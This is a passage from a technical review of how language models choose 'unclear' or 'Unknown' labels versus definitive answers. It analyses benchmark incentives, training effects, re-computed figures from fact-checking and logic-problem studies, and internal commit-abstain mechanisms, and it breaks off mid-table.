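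o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When the prompt required a best guess every time, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate (21.8% against 20.2%). Its lower accuracy in the first test therefore came from abstaining rather than from having less knowledge.

In another experiment, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. When the prompt didn't mention grading, this lowered accuracy for all four models by 3 to 13 percentage points. With a penalty of 1 for each error, all four scored higher than before, and GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject this change, even though it made the models more reliable.

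These results show that guessing raises scores on most benchmarks, but not how much of the guessing in current models comes from that incentive. On its web page about the preprint, *why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" and argues that most of them encourage guessing. A model can give the same wrong answer because it lacks a fact or because training has discouraged it from abstaining. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), which otherwise builds on the argument, points out that Kalai and colleagues name both causes without separating them in an experiment.

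### Does reasoning training reduce abstention?

If right-or-wrong rewards discourage abstention, training with those rewards should make models abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues found some evidence that it does. They measured abstention recall, mostly at a sampling temperature of 0.8. Abstention recall is the share of questions a model abstained on, out of those where it should have. Another model judged whether each reply was an abstention, and it agreed with human judgments 88% of the time.

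In their best-known finding, training a model to reason reduces abstention by 24% on average. The average covers two reasoning models, each compared with the ordinary model it was built from. One was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that learned from DeepSeek R1, and the other was s1.1, built from Qwen 2.5 32B. Both were worse at abstaining even on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning had made their answers more accurate. When a problem lacked a necessary number, they often made one up.

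The 24% is weaker evidence for the incentive argument than it may seem. Both models learned by imitating reasoning texts from another model, so neither was directly rewarded for correct answers. They may have learned to always finish with an answer because nearly all the problems in such texts have one.

A more direct test compared versions of Tulu 3 from each stage of training. Training on example replies and then on preferences between replies increased abstention in most of the six groups. The final stage, reinforcement learning with rewards for answers a program can check, reduced it. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that such clear-cut rewards make models worse at handling uncertain questions, as one would expect from the incentive argument.

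Rewards don't explain all of these results. Abstention on questions whose context lacked a necessary detail fell sharply during the first training stage, when Tulu 3 was only imitating example replies. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples included too few questions of this kind. Preference training made Tulu 3 abstain more, and it also made the model more overconfident in Moon's multiple-choice test. The two tests used different questions, but the results suggest that abstaining depends on more than low confidence in the alternatives.

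When Kirichenko and colleagues raised the reasoning limit of s1.1 from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its answers became more accurate, but abstention stayed the same on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and fell on another. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. The reasoning texts often contained doubt that was missing from the final answer. Increasing model size from 8 to 405 billion parameters also made almost no difference to abstention, so a model does not seem to learn when to abstain just by knowing more.

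AbstentionBench tested models from 2024 and early 2025, so its results may not hold for newer ones. GPT-5-mini, a newer reasoning model, declined to answer 63% of the SimpleQA questions. AbstentionBench also asked for free-text replies, usually without offering an option to abstain, whereas a labelling prompt names "unclear" as an option. Moon found that naming the abstaining reply affects abstention far more than stating a threshold does.

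Reinforcement learning can also improve abstention if the reward gives credit for it. He and colleagues trained two small models, rewarding them for "not enough info" whenever it was the right label. For "support" and "refute", the models earned the full reward only if they also found all the relevant evidence. On four data sets that include the "not enough info" label, the share of those claims the models got right rose in seven of the eight comparisons, in one case from 42% to 67%. Results on the other two labels also improved, so the models had not simply learned to abstain more often. But the training also taught them to search better, and no comparison isolates the effect of rewarding abstention.

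### Objections to the incentive argument

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) rejects the idea that a model guesses because guessing is rewarded. It argues that a model never chooses between answering and withholding an answer, because it only computes the next token. On this view, rewards can change the style of the text, but the model will produce text in any case.

This is a fair description of how the model works, and it explains why "unclear" doesn't act as a threshold. But the incentive argument doesn't require the model to deliberate. Training can raise or lower the probability of "unclear" like that of any other token. If a reward makes "unclear" more likely after claims with insufficient evidence, the model will abstain more often on such claims.

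*Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) attributes false statements to the design of the models. It cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can learn every computable function, and that every model must therefore produce some false statements. If so, better grading could reduce errors but not eliminate them.

Kalai and colleagues reply that a model that makes no false statements is easy to build. It could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, use a calculator for sums, and say "I don't know" to everything else. Such a model would be of little use for most purposes, but it shows that limits on what a model can learn don't force it to answer wrongly, because it can abstain. No model can know when every small-town library opened, but it can label a claim about a date it doesn't know "unclear".

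*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models' internal states reflect whether a problem is solvable, even when their replies don't indicate that it is unsolvable. For these models, this is evidence against a related objection, that models abstain too little only because they can't distinguish the questions they can answer from those they can't. If that were true, better rewards wouldn't help.

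## How often do models choose "unclear", and is it too rarely?

Models choose "unclear" for under 10% of items in some tests and nearly 70% in others, and rewording the prompt can change a single model's rate several-fold. Some models choose the label too rarely and others too often. Several make both mistakes, choosing "unclear" for items they would have labeled correctly and giving wrong definitive labels to other items.

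### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

The *Global-Liar* study, published in January 2024, tested versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 released in March and June 2023. For their main results, Mirza and colleagues used 300 claims from before September 2021, when the models' training data ended. Half were true statements from newspapers, and half were false ones that the news agency AFP had debunked. Each model judged each claim five times at several temperatures from 0 to 2, and its most common answer counted as its verdict.

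The March version of GPT-4 stayed near 80% accuracy at every temperature, while the June versions of GPT-3.5 lost accuracy as the temperature rose. Taking the majority verdict from five runs helped only at high temperatures. The table gives the verdicts at T = 0.

| Model | True claims called "unclear" | False claims called "unclear" | False claims called "true" | True claims called "false" | Accuracy on all 300 | Accuracy of definitive labels |
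|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 March | 9 | 57 | 32 | 0 | 67.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-3.5 June | 15 | 45 | 39 | 1 | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-3.5-16K June | 14 | 46 | 37 | 3 | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4 March | 9 | 19 | 27 | 0 | 81.7% | 90.1% |
| GPT-4 June | 42 | 12 | 21 | 1 | 74.7% | 91.1% |

GPT-4 March labelled 28 of the 300 claims "unclear". Of the other 272, it got 245 right and 27 wrong, so its accuracy was 90.1% on the claims it decided and 81.7% on all 300.

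Between March and June, the number of claims GPT-4 labelled "unclear" nearly doubled, from 28 to 54. It got 21 fewer claims right and five fewer wrong, and its remaining labels were about as accurate as before. Mirza and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 became less accurate, but they count every "unclear" as an error. They do the same when comparing world regions. GPT-4 June scored 48% on African claims and 88% on North American ones, and part of that gap may be due to abstention.

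Of GPT-3.5 March's 66 "unclear" verdicts, 57 were on false claims, whereas 42 of GPT-4 June's 54 were on true ones. Treating "unclear" as a mild form of "false" would therefore have been mostly right for GPT-3.5 March but mostly wrong for GPT-4 June.

Nearly all the errors were false claims that the models called "true". Mirza and colleagues suggest that the models had seen many of the true statements in training, since these came from major newspapers. On another 300 claims from after the training cutoff, accuracy dropped and, as one would hope, the models chose "unclear" more often.

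### Did forcing a verdict make the models less accurate?

Mirza and colleagues also ran four of the models with a prompt that allowed only "true" or "false". They concluded that forcing a decision brings no gain and can make verdicts less accurate. Their evidence is a large difference in F1 score, a measure that combines two kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of true claims the model called "true", FP is the number of false claims it called "true", and FN is the number of true claims it missed. GPT-4 March scored 91.3% with three labels and 77.8% with two.

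However, the two scores are based on different claims. The three-label score covers the 272 claims GPT-4 March had decided, and the two-label score covers the 28 it had called "unclear", which were probably harder. F1 also ignores false claims correctly called "false", which matters here because 19 of the 28 were false.

The published figures are precise enough to recover the counts. For the 28 claims, which included nine true ones, an F1 of 77.78% fits only if GPT-4 March called seven of the nine true claims "true" and two of the 19 false claims "true". It then got 7 + 17 = 24 of the 28 right. The same calculation works for the other three models. (It assumes that every forced reply was "true" or "false", which held for 99.4% of them.)

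| Model | Claims called "unclear" | Right when forced to decide | Accuracy when forced | Accuracy on the other claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 March | 66 | 55 | 83% | 86% |
| GPT-3.5 June | 60 | 41 | 68% | 83% |
| GPT-4 March | 28 | 24 | 86% | 90% |
| GPT-4 June | 54 | 35 | 65% | 91% |

When forced to decide, the models gave the right verdict on most of the claims they had called "unclear". If GPT-4 March's other verdicts had stayed the same, the two-label prompt would have raised its accuracy on all 300 claims from 81.7% to 89.7%. It would have added 24 right verdicts and four errors, so abstaining on these claims would have been better only if an error did more than six times as much harm as a right verdict did good.

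For both March versions, the "unclear" claims were barely harder than the rest. The June versions used the label better, since they got about a third of their "unclear" claims wrong when forced to decide.

### When an "Unknown" option costs 20 points

Newer models can abstain far more often. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025, revised 2026), Ling, Liu and colleagues tested small, inexpensive versions of recent commercial models on logic problems. Each problem gives some facts and a conclusion, and the model has to say whether the conclusion is true or false. Some of the problems came from FLD, a computer-generated collection whose problems can take up to 20 steps of deduction. The rest came from FOLIO, whose problems are written by people and require fewer steps. All 1,000 problems had a definite answer, so "Unknown" was never correct.

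Adding "Unknown" to the allowed answers cut accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures and excludes the "Unknown" answers.

| Model | Problems | Accuracy without the option | Accuracy with the option | Share "Unknown" | Accuracy of definitive labels with the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
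| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% | 94% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 93% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 88% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% | 94% |

In all six rows, the definitive labels were more accurate when the model could abstain. Abstaining removed more right answers than wrong ones, about 20 versus 15 for every 100 problems. But without that option the models had been right about four times as often as they were wrong, so they did abstain more often on the harder problems.

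Ling and colleagues then had the models answer the problems they had abstained on, again without the option to abstain. The models got 66.1% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A model could get this score by reliably answering about 32% of the problems (2 × 0.661 − 1) and guessing on the rest. It could also get this score by somewhat favoring the right answer on most problems, without high confidence on any of them. In that case, someone who requires 75% confidence before accepting a label would still want the model to abstain.

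The wording of the option hardly affected how often models chose it. When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the rate changed by 2.5 points on average and 6.2 at most. One model wrote that it could not determine the answer and would choose "'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty".

Ling and colleagues see this as evidence that an extra option triggers abstention even without real doubt, but another explanation also fits. In both collections, "Unknown" is one of the original labels and means that the facts settle the conclusion neither way. A model that fails to find a proof may wrongly infer that none exists, and it then needs an option for that answer, whatever the option is called. Removing the option reveals that the conclusion must be either true or false. When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had abstained, the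 models attributed it to the problem rather than their own ability in at least 94.6% of cases, which fits this second explanation.

It would also help explain why the same change barely affected four sets of multiple-choice questions, where accuracy fell by 1.2 points on average and no model chose "Unknown" more than 7.4% of the time. A model can compare four proposed answers and pick the best without proving any of them. Relabelling the logic problems as A, B and C left the rate of "Unknown" almost unchanged, so the letters themselves don't explain the difference. Ling and colleagues did not test true-or-false questions of plain fact, so we don't know whether models would abstain as often on a claim such as the one about the bridge at Arnfeld.

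Temperature also had little influence on how often models chose "Unknown". The rate rose by at most 7.4 points between T = 0 and T = 2. Moving the option to a different place in the list changed the rate by at most 4.1 points.

### Does the model have the answer and then discard it?

Ling and colleagues argue that the models often reach the correct answer in earlier layers, but that the last layers replace it with "Unknown". A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output is converted into scores for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of what the model would have answered at each stage.

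They applied it to three versions of Olmo-3-7B and compared prompts with and without the "Unknown" option. The option made the word "Unknown" more probable mainly in the last eight of 33 layers. In those layers, the word's log-probability rose by an average of 13.9 in the version trained on example replies, 4.7 in the version with only pretraining, and 0.6 in a version that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

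This result is weaker than it looks. Any word the prompt lists as an allowed answer should become more likely where the answer comes, especially in a model trained to follow instructions. Ling and colleagues also acknowledge that they read only "Unknown" from the middle layers, not "true" or "false", so they did not observe a correct answer being replaced.

The second piece of evidence comes from the reasoning that the three commercial models wrote before answering. A separate small model read each piece of reasoning and judged which conclusion it supported. When the answer was "Unknown", the reasoning supported the correct label 40.6% of the time and the opposite label 37.4% of the time. This difference is too small to rule out an even split. The models' accuracy after the "Unknown" option was removed is therefore better evidence that they could have answered some of these problems.

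Training on example replies does seem to encourage models to choose "Unknown" on problems that have a definite answer. In the two smallest of four Gemma 4 models from Google, the instruction-tuned version (trained to follow instructions) was more accurate than the pretrained one but made this mistake more often. Ling and colleagues suggest that the training examples reward abstaining in the same way whether a question has no answer or is just too hard for the model. The difference mostly disappeared in the two largest models, with 26 and 31 billion parameters, so leading models may be less prone to this than the small ones in the main test.

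### Too much and too little on the same claims

A test set in which "unclear" is sometimes the correct label can show both when a model wrongly chooses that label and when it wrongly avoids it. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) tested three small open models on 2,035 scientific and clinical claims, each paired with five sentences from a source text. The models had to choose "Support", "Contradict" or "Not Enough Evidence" for each claim. The answer key gives "Not Enough Evidence" for 50.4% of the claims.

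In the next table, precision is the share of a model's "Not Enough Evidence" labels that match the key, and recall is the share of claims labeled "Not Enough Evidence" in the key that the model also gave that label.

| Model | Share labelled "Not Enough Evidence" | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 63.9% | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.0% | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 48.2% | 0.84 | 0.80 |

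Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 overused the "unclear" label. Qwen3 gave it to 289 of the 858 supported claims. Llama 3.1 gave it to 206 of the supported claims and 61 of the 152 contradicted ones.

Mistral's share is close to the key's because two kinds of mistake nearly cancel. It missed about 205 of the claims that should have received the label, and called 179 of those "Support". It also gave the label to about 160 claims that had enough evidence. Qwen3 used the label far too often, but it called only 35 claims "Support" when the evidence was insufficient.

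Some of the apparent overuse of "Not Enough Evidence" may be justified, because it is a reasonable answer when the evidence is missing from the prompt. The answer key reflects the full source text, but the models saw only five sentences, and for about 6% of a development set those five included none of the relevant evidence. Retrieval can greatly affect accuracy. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) replaced retrieved passages with the ones human annotators had chosen, and accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points.

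The results may also partly reflect how Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues built the test. All the "Not Enough Evidence" claims come from one data set and all the "Contradict" claims from another, so a model could do well by responding to differences in style. Usmanova and colleagues show that this is plausible, because on one of their four data sets, simple classifiers that saw only the claim did better than language models that also saw evidence.

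Lakshmi Narayanan and colleagues also tried to prevent unsupported verdicts with an external rule. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one sentence supports another, checked each claim, and the system returned "Not Enough Evidence" whenever this model disagreed with the larger model's verdict. For Qwen3, the rule corrected 11 wrong verdicts but overturned 133 right ones, and the share of "Not Enough Evidence" rose to 71.8%.

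The smaller model identified only 5% of the claims that lacked evidence, partly because of how the software turned its probabilities into a label. The software compared the probability of support with that of contradiction and ignored "neutral", the model's equivalent of "unclear". For most of the claims the model got wrong, "neutral" had over 90% of the probability, but the software based the label on the small remainder.

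### How much the prompt matters

In Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, the models had to judge 84 false health claims, each of which misrepresents a real scientific study. They could answer "Correct", "Incorrect" or "Not Enough Information". Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou used both a concise prompt and a detailed one with fact-checking instructions. These are the results when the models received the full text of the study:

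| Model | Prompt | "Correct" (wrong) | "Incorrect" (right) | "Not Enough Information" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Concise | 20.6% | 32.5% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5 | Detailed | 15.9% | 74.6% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Concise | 32.1% | 19.8% | 45.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Detailed | 38.6% | 44.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Concise | 30.6% | 39.7% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Detailed | 23.8% | 73.4% | 2.8% |

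The detailed prompt made all three models answer "Not Enough Information" much less often. With GPT-5 and Qwen3-32B, the share of right verdicts rose and the share of wrong ones fell. With Claude Opus 4.7, both shares rose, so abstaining less can also come with more errors.

The detailed prompt did not always have this effect. It raised Claude Opus 4.7's rate of "Not Enough Information" from 16.7% to 21.8% when the model received selected passages instead of the full study. Because every claim is false, the test also can't distinguish a model that interprets the study correctly from one that simply tends to answer "Incorrect".

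At the other extreme, *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that models rarely abstained. The researchers tested 15 models at temperature zero on claims that the American fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated. The models could choose one of six degrees of truth or "Not enough information". When given summaries of fact-checking articles, most models chose "Not enough information" for fewer than 10% of claims.

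Even these low rates of abstention may be too high, because the summaries included the article about the claim itself for 97% of the claims. If a model should abstain only on the other 3%, one that abstains on 10% does so more than three times as often as it should. DeVerna and colleagues used this standard and found that abstentions had low precision and recall. The models abstained on many claims for which they had the article and gave a verdict on many for which they didn't. Their accuracy at deciding when to abstain was still high, because a model that never abstains is right 97% of the time by this standard. The standard is only approximate, since a model may know the answer without the article.

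### "Neutral", "tie" and "none of the above"

Models also vary in how often they choose other labels that let them avoid taking a side. These labels are not always abstentions, because a text can be neutral and two answers can be equally good. *MultiSoc-4D* (2026) compares how people and four chatbots labelled the sentiment of 500 Bengali social media posts. People chose "neutral" for 316 posts, ChatGPT for 446, Gemini for 460, Grok for 470 and Claude for only 173. Claude chose "negative" for 231 posts, while people chose it for 90. The study's description of language models as "risk-averse" classifiers therefore does not fit all four chatbots.

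Inoshita and colleagues, whose study of emotion labels also included "neutral", found that models differed from people in both directions under a single prompt. GPT-5.4-mini used "neutral" 12 percentage points less often than people did, Llama 3.1 8B 14 points less often and Qwen3-8B 16 points more often. Although Qwen3-8B's rate was the furthest from people's, it was the best at ranking the comments by how likely people were to call them neutral, with a rank correlation of 0.36 against 0.18 to 0.30 for the other models.

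How often a model declares a tie between two answers depends heavily on how it is asked. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a model that graded two answers separately gave them the same grade 66.5% of the time, but when it compared the same answers directly, it declared a tie in only 3.9% of cases. Many of the original ties came from a coarse grading scale. In 3,662 pairs where the grades were equal but one answer was better according to the reference, the model picked a winner 97.9% of the time when comparing directly and agreed with the reference in 78.5% of cases. People on the public website Chatbot Arena declare a tie in about 11% of votes for a typical pair of models and about 21% when the two models are closely matched, according to *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026).

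Models seem to have trouble choosing "none of the above" correctly. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) reports that accuracy on questions with this option reached only 57.7% even after fine-tuning designed to improve it, well below accuracy on ordinary questions.

On legal questions, by contrast, models chose the uncertain option too often. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) asked models about court opinions and offered "Unknown/Hard to Say" as an answer. For most of the models, uncertain answers caused more of the disagreement with human annotators than opposite answers did. However, the models chose this option more often on questions that divided the three annotators, so their use of it was at least partly justified.

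### Measuring underuse

Frequency alone can't show whether a model uses "unclear" too rarely, but it does limit how closely the model's labels can match people's. If Grok called 470 posts "neutral" and people called 316 neutral, at most 316 of Grok's labels can match, so its precision is at most 67%. Claude's 173 "neutral" labels can cover at most 55% of the posts that people called neutral. When the two frequencies are similar, as with Mistral, they show almost nothing about whether the model gave the label to the right posts.

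Some "unclear" labels may not come from the model, so it helps to check their source before counting them. *FLARE* (Madhavan, Antonie and Scott, 2025) had GPT-4 Turbo sort 900 texts about elections into six kinds of manipulation. The software recorded "Inconclusive" if none of six runs gave a label in the required format. This happened for 1.4% of texts with a plain prompt and 52.9% with a prompt that included two examples of each category. Of the 476 cases with the second prompt, 337 were formatting failures. Some replies contained a valid label with an extra word in front. Others said "None" or "Not Applicable", which may have been attempts to abstain, since the prompt offered no way to do so.

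Recall measures underuse of "unclear" directly, but precision is needed too, because a model that always abstains has perfect recall. Precision also depends on the mix of items. Ling and colleagues gave their models a further 600 logic problems whose correct answer was "Unknown". The models chose it for 85.1% of these, and for 34.5% of the problems where it was wrong. If "Unknown" were correct for half of a test set, 71% of the "Unknown" labels would be right (85.1 out of 85.1 + 34.5). If it were correct for only a tenth, 22% would be right, although the models would behave the same way on each problem. Researchers should therefore measure precision on a sample with the same mix as the texts they plan to label.

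Test items whose correct label is "unclear" also have to be realistic. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) tested a small classifier on 54 claims with related but insufficient evidence. The classifier recognised 69% of them when its training examples of "not enough information" used closely related passages, 22% when they used random, irrelevant passages, and none when they used a placeholder instead of evidence. A classifier can learn to notice that a passage is off-topic without learning to judge whether a relevant one is sufficient. A test that pairs claims only with irrelevant passages would miss this weakness.

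Even if a test set has only true and false claims, as *Global-Liar* does, one can count a claim as deserving "unclear" if the model gets it wrong when it has to choose true or false. For GPT-4 March, this gives 31 claims, made up of 27 it got wrong when "unclear" was an option and four it called "unclear" but got wrong when it had to choose. It abstained on only four of the 31, so its recall was 13%. The next table gives the figures for all four models, calculated from the counts above. A model that abstained at random would have a recall about equal to the share of all claims it called "unclear".

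| Model | Share of claims called "unclear" | Claims it gets wrong when it decides | Of these, called "unclear" | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 March | 22% | 43 | 11 | 26% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 June | 20% | 59 | 19 | 32% | 32% |
| GPT-4 March | 9% | 31 | 4 | 13% | 14% |
| GPT-4 June | 18% | 41 | 19 | 46% | 35% |

Lucky guesses make precision look somewhat too low, because "unclear" counts as the wrong label for any claim the model would have guessed correctly. Even so, by this measure all four models abstained too rarely on the claims they would get wrong. The two March versions did barely better than random abstention, although GPT-3.5 March used "unclear" more than any other model in the study. GPT-4 June was best at choosing when to use the label, but it still gave a wrong verdict on more than half of the claims where it should have abstained.

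## What happens inside a model when it commits instead of abstaining?

One explanation for such wrong verdicts is that a model is more likely to produce definitive tokens once it reaches a decision boundary. Two studies from 2026 found such a boundary, one in the model's internal activity and the other in its confidence. However, the confidence at which a model starts to answer varies by question, model and prompt. Models also abstain on many questions they could have answered.

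### The margin before the first token

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, reduce the decision to one number. They take the logits just before the model writes its first token and compute

Δ = (highest logit of any answering token) − (highest logit of any abstaining token)

The commit-abstain margin is zero or more when the model favours answering and negative when it favours abstaining. The abstaining tokens are 17 words that models often use when they start to decline a question, such as "Unclear", "Unknown", "Cannot" and "Sorry". Every other token in the vocabulary counts as an answering token.

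Temperature divides the margin Δ by T, which never changes its sign. For the library at Arnfeld, "true" had a probability of 0.50 and "unclear" 0.30 at T = 1, so the margin is ln(0.50 / 0.30), or 0.51. It becomes 0.26 at T = 2 and 2.55 at T = 0.2. Greedy decoding chooses "true" at all three temperatures. Sampling chooses "true" about 1.7 times as often as "unclear" at T = 1 and about 13 times as often at T = 0.2.

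The margin compares only two tokens, so it misses cases where several abstaining words share the probability. With greedy decoding, its sign still correctly predicted the model's behaviour in 97.6% of cases. In most of the exceptions, the model began to answer and then abstained.

Nguyen and colleagues tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, two each from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They took 1,000 questions from each of three data sets. The unanswerable questions in KUQ are ones that nobody can answer yet, and those in SQuAD 2.0 are about a passage that doesn't contain the answer. Each question in MuSiQue requires several documents, and one of these is missing for the unanswerable questions.

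The mean AUROC was 0.811, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question has a higher margin than a randomly chosen unanswerable one. AUROC ranged from 0.640 for Llama 3.2 3B on SQuAD 2.0 to 0.913 for Qwen 3.5 9B on MuSiQue. The margin therefore contains information about whether a question has an answer. But the margin still favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, with model averages from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

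The opposite error was about as common, with the margin favouring abstention on 29% of the answerable questions. The next table gives the ten-model averages, calculated from each model's published results.

| Data set | Unanswerable, but the margin favours answering | Answerable, but the margin favours abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| KUQ | 33% | 24% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 39% | 22% |
| MuSiQue | 10% | 42% |

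These models have no general preference for answering. On MuSiQue, Llama 3.1 8B leaned towards abstaining on 74% of the answerable questions and towards answering on under 2% of the unanswerable ones. On SQuAD 2.0, Ministral 3 14B leaned towards abstaining on only 5% of the answerable questions and towards answering on 52% of the unanswerable ones. Even for the same model, a cutoff at zero can be too low or too high depending on the data.

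Some of the errors are debatable. One SQuAD 2.0 question is "Many of whose key figures returned to parliament?", but the passage is about a party many of whose key figures did not return. Ministral 3 3B replied "Labour's key figures did not return." The answer key lists the question as unanswerable, so this counts as an unsupported answer, but a reader might call it a reasonable correction of a false premise.

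### Which components move the margin

Each layer of a language model contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block called an MLP, which processes the result. Each head and MLP adds its output to a running total, and the model computes its final logits from that total. The margin is therefore approximately a sum of one term per component, plus a constant. A positive term pushes the model towards answering and a negative one towards abstaining.

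For example, one KUQ question is whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement can improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The answer key treats this as an open research problem. Llama 3.2 3B answered yes, with a margin of +7.94. The MLP in layer 19 contributed +8.27. The MLPs in layers 21 and 27 contributed −2.29 and −2.73, which was not enough to bring the margin below zero.

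A sum like this doesn't show what would happen without the MLP in layer 19, because later components respond to the output of earlier ones. To find the components that matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each candidate an adjustable setting from 0 (off) to 1 (fully on). They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted all the settings together to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued the adjustment in two versions, one that constantly pushed every setting toward 1 and one that pushed every setting toward 0.

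Almost half of the dials followed the pressure, so their components made little difference. Nguyen and colleagues called a component commitment-promoting if its dial stayed up against downward pressure, and abstention-promoting if its dial stayed down against upward pressure. Together, these components form what they call the commit-abstain circuit, which contains between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%. They fitted dials for only 72 to 87 preselected candidates per model, which limits how large the circuit could be. But when they tried up to four times as many candidates in three models, the circuit grew by at most three components.

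Nguyen and colleagues also tracked the total of the contributions from layer to layer on unanswerable questions. The total rose through the first 80% of the layers whether or not the model abstained. It then fell sharply when the model abstained, but when the model answered, it kept rising until about 90% of the way through and fell less. They conclude that early layers build up commitment, and that the model answers when later layers correct it too weakly.

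Each of the two kinds of component is named for whether its contribution to the margin is larger on answerable or on unanswerable questions. The names can mislead because they don't indicate the direction in which a component pushes. The last row of this table is close to an example that Nguyen and colleagues give, and the other two rows follow from the same rule.

| Average contribution on answerable questions | Average contribution on unanswerable questions | Name |
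|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | commitment-promoting |
| −2 | 0 | abstention-promoting |
| +0.3 | +1.5 | abstention-promoting |

The component in the first row pushes towards abstaining exactly when the model should abstain, yet it counts as commitment-promoting. This would explain why the models answered more often, rather than less often, when Nguyen and colleagues removed the commitment-promoting components. On average, 31.7% of the test questions switched from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% switched the other way. The AUROC fell by 0.17, compared with 0.07 when they removed the same number of components at random. The removed components evidently contributed a lot to the models' ability to tell unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

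Removing the abstention-promoting components also led to more answers. It switched 17.1% of the questions to answering and 7.8% to abstaining, but the AUROC fell by only 0.03.

Strengthening the components had effects closer to what their names suggest. When Nguyen and colleagues tripled the output of commitment-promoting components, the models wrongly abstained on 21.0% of answerable questions, down from 32.0%, but gave unsupported answers to 41.8% of unanswerable ones, up from 29.6%. Tripling the output of abstention-promoting components increased wrong abstentions and reduced unsupported answers by almost the same amounts.

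Scaling the commitment-promoting components to a thousand times their normal output almost eliminated wrong abstentions, but scaling the abstention-promoting ones by the same amount still left about 26% of the unanswerable questions with an unsupported answer. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that the abstention signals are inherently weaker. But an output this strong outweighs everything else in the running total, so we can learn little from it about the balance in an ordinary run.

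Removing or strengthening a component is an intervention, so these experiments show that the components affect the decision. They don't show that this is the components' purpose, because a component may do several jobs and removing it stops all of them.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small classifier on the separate contributions of the circuit's components to decide whether to answer or abstain. It decided correctly on 81.4% of the test questions, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. A classifier of the same size trained on randomly chosen components outside the circuit reached about 69%, so the labelled training examples alone don't account for the gain. The models' internal activity therefore contains information about whether a question can be answered that is lost when the contributions are added up.

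### Does low confidence lead to abstention?

The margin shows which side of the boundary a model is on, but not how confident the model was in its answer. Kumaran and colleagues studied the link between the two in four phases, using the four-option factual questions for which they had fitted GPT-4o's scaling temperature.

In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four answers. Kumaran and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the probability of its chosen answer, rescaled with the fitted temperature. In a separate prompt, they showed the model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence by picking one of ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

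The second phase used the same 1,000 questions but added a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt said that some questions might have no correct answer and added "It's better to be safe than sorry." Every question did have a correct answer among the options. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong.

In the first phase, GPT-4o answered 637 questions correctly and 363 incorrectly. When it could abstain, it answered 300 correctly and 134 incorrectly, so it lost about three correct answers for every two errors it avoided. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only slightly, from 63.7% to 69.1%, although it abstained on more than half of the questions.

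Kumaran and colleagues then fitted a curve that predicts abstention in the second phase from confidence in the first. For a question of average difficulty, it has the form

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + exp((c − c₅₀) / w))

where c is the confidence and c₅₀ is the confidence at which the model is as likely to abstain as to answer. The width w measures how gradual the change is. (Kumaran and colleagues call w the policy temperature, but it is neither a sampling temperature nor a scaling temperature.) The last two columns of the table follow from the fitted values.

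| Model | Abstained | c₅₀ | w, in percentage points | Chance of abstaining at 50% confidence | Chance of abstaining at 90% confidence |
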